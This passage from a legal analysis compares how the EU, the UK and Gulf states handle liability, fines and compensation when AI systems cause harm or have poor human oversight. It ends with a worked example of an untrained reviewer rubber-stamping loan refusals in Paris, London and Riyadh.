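The AI Act gives people a right to complain but no right to damages. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a deployer had not followed the instructions or had failed to suspend the system when it should have, the court could have presumed that this fault caused the system's output.

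The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in autumn 2026 that the Commission had neglected AI liability. Other members have proposed adding liability provisions to the AI Act.

Without that directive, claims against deployers rest mainly on national law. A claimant alleging negligence usually has to prove that the deployer was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. If the deployer trained an overseer poorly, the claimant must use records held by the deployer to show that a better-trained overseer would have changed the result.

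#### The revised Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive makes claims against producers easier. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and for the first time it expressly includes software and AI systems. A manufacturer that was not careless must still pay for harm caused by its defective product. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

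The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. Courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. If the provider of the triage tool in Porto had left out the controls that Article 14 requires, the dead patient's family could argue that the court should presume the tool was defective.

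The hospital is a user of the tool, so the family would have to sue it under medical negligence law instead. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer only in special cases, mainly if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control.

The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data that people do not use for work. An unfair refusal of a job or loan normally causes none of these. Rejected applicants are more likely to rely on discrimination law or the GDPR, which allows compensation for financial loss and distress. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that claimants must show actual damage from a GDPR breach, but that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

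Article 110 of the AI Act has applied since 27 July 2026. It adds the Act to the EU law on representative actions, so an approved consumer organisation could also sue the bank in Lille if the bank's breaches harmed borrowers as a group. This is unlikely to help job applicants, because they are not consumers when they apply for work.

### UK fines on organisations and sanctions on individuals

The ICO can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the UK's rules on automated decisions. The limit for failing to complete a data protection impact assessment is half that. The ICO usually gives public bodies a reprimand instead of a fine, except in the most serious cases.

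There appears to be no case in which the ICO has fined an organisation for breaking the rules on automated decisions. Its closest AI cases ended without a fine:

- In 2023 it issued a preliminary notice to Snap over the risk assessment for its My AI chatbot. It closed the case the next year after Snap had carried out a fuller assessment.
- In 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees.

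Authorities elsewhere in Europe have fined companies under similar rules without relying on the AI Act. Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because couriers had no proper way to get a human to intervene in its algorithms' decisions. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had not properly explained its automated refusals of credit card applications.

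#### What financial regulators can do to a manager

The FCA and the PRA can fine a senior manager for a failure in the part of the business assigned to them. The law sets no upper limit on these fines. The regulators can also publicly criticise the manager or ban them from working in the industry. FCA rules forbid the firm from paying an FCA fine for the manager, so it affects the manager more directly than an ICO fine on the company.

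Fines on individuals can be much smaller than those on firms. The PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the bank's failed IT migration, whereas the PRA and the FCA had fined TSB itself £48.65 million. The case did not involve an AI system, but it is relevant to firms that buy AI because it concerned the supervision of a supplier.

Cases about automated systems have so far mostly ended in fines on firms. In 2024 two UK regulators fined Citigroup's London trading business £61.6 million. A trader had meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked part of the order, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up with hundreds of warnings without reading them all. The system was not AI, but the case is relevant to human oversight because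 the regulators blamed weak controls and did not accept the trader's click as oversight.

In the same year, the FCA fined Starling Bank £29 million. Starling's automated screening had for years compared customers with only a fraction of the UK's financial sanctions list, and nobody had noticed. A firm can therefore face a large fine for a monitoring failure even when the person responsible keeps their job.

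#### Claims by individuals in the United Kingdom

People in the UK can claim compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach of data protection law. Employment tribunals can also award compensation for discrimination, with no upper limit. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, lost access to the app after failing its facial recognition checks. He brought a race discrimination claim and received a settlement in 2024, so the tribunal never decided whether the checks were discriminatory.

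The EU's revised product liability rules do not generally apply in the UK. The UK equivalent, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, does not clearly cover software supplied without a physical product.

### Fines, licences and contracts in the Gulf

The main fines that could affect AI in the Gulf come from data protection laws, and the amounts vary widely:

| Law | Maximum administrative or statutory fine |
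|---|---|
| Saudi Personal Data Protection Law | SAR 5 million (about $1.3 million) for most breaches, which can double for repeat offences |
| Qatar's Law No. 13 of 2016 | QAR 5 million (about $1.4 million) |
| Abu Dhabi Global Market regulations | $28 million |
| Dubai International Financial Centre law | Up to $100,000 for listed breaches, with larger fines possible for serious ones |
| UAE Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021 | Left to a Cabinet decision |

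These fines are for misusing personal data, so an organisation does not incur one just by having a poor overseer. The Dubai centre comes closest to an exception, because a firm there breaks a binding rule if it uses AI for high-risk processing without an autonomous systems officer.

Financial regulators have powers other than fines. A bank in Qatar needs the central bank's approval before it deploys a high-risk AI system, so poor oversight arrangements could prevent the launch. Central banks can also restrict or withdraw a bank's licence, which is a far greater threat than any fine in the table. In the UAE, supervisors can use the central bank's 2026 note on AI when they judge how well a bank manages its risks.

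Saudi Arabia's AI guidelines carry no penalties of their own. According to CMS, they are non-binding unless linked to enforceable laws, and SDAIA enforces mainly through the Personal Data Protection Law. An employer therefore still risks enforcement if it ignores privacy advice in the AI Risk Management Framework that repeats that law's requirements.

A contract can make a guideline binding. SDAIA's generative AI guideline for government includes human review of all outputs. If a ministry wrote this review into a contract for drafting reports, a supplier that skipped it could lose the contract or have to pay damages. Because the duty would come from the contract, normally only the ministry could enforce it, and members of the public who received a wrong decision would gain little from it.

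### Example: an incompetent overseer in Paris, London and Riyadh

Suppose three lenders, one each in Paris, London and Riyadh, start using the same new tool in March 2028 to score applicants for personal loans. Each has a turnover equivalent to €1 billion. Each has an untrained temporary worker review its refusals, and the worker confirms them all without opening the files. Six months later, each lender discovers that 900 of the applicants it refused should have received loans. Assume the laws have not changed since December 2026, except that France has appointed its authorities.

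#### Paris

The lender breached Article 26(2) of the AI Act by assigning oversight to someone without the necessary competence or training. The breach was complete as soon as it made the assignment, before the tool refused anyone. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €30 million.

The French data protection authority could also act under the GDPR. Because the review is only nominal, the refusals still count as solely automated, so they are unlawful unless an exception applies. The maximum fine for that is 4% of the lender's turnover, which is €40 million and more than the maximum under the AI Act. An authority setting the AI Act fine must take account of any fine the lender has already received for the same conduct.

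The AI Act provides no penalty for the director who chose the worker, or for the worker.

#### London

No general UK law required the lender to appoint an overseer. But the worker's clicks do not count as meaningful human involvement, so the refusals were solely automated, and the lender owed applicants the four safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR, including human intervention. If it told applicants that a person had decided and offered none of these safeguards, the ICO could fine it up to the equivalent of €40 million. If it had offered all four and followed the other rules on automated decisions, it might not have breached those rules, even with the same untrained worker.

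The FCA could act separately if the lender had broken its rules on treating customers well. It could also fine or ban the senior manager responsible for lending if they had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A manager who asked once whether "a human is in the loop" but never checked how many refusals the worker had overturned would have a weak defence.

#### Riyadh

No general AI law penalises the lender for assigning the wrong person. SDAIA could fine it up to SAR 5 million if it had also broken the Personal Data Protection Law, for example by skipping a required impact assessment. The Saudi central bank, which licenses lenders, could intervene if the refusals broke its rules on lending or risk management.

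| | Paris | London | Riyadh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the poor choice of overseer itself break a general rule? | Yes, Article 26(2) | No, but it makes the decisions solely automated | No |
| Highest fixed limit on a fine for the lender | €40 million (GDPR); €30 million (AI Act) | Equivalent of €40 million (ICO); no limit (FCA) | SAR 5 million, if it broke data protection law |
| Sanction on a manager | None under the AI Act | Fine or ban by the FCA | None under the AI framework |
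| Main route to compensation | GDPR claim or consumer group action | Financial Ombudsman Service or a court claim | Court claim under data protection law |

The 900 applicants would not automatically receive any of the fines. The London applicants have the simplest route to compensation, because the Financial Ombudsman Service is free and can order a lender to pay without a court case. In Paris and Riyadh, applicants who wanted damages would probably have to prove what the refusal cost them, such as higher interest paid elsewhere. Many would never find out they should have received a loan unless the lender reopened its refusals and told them.
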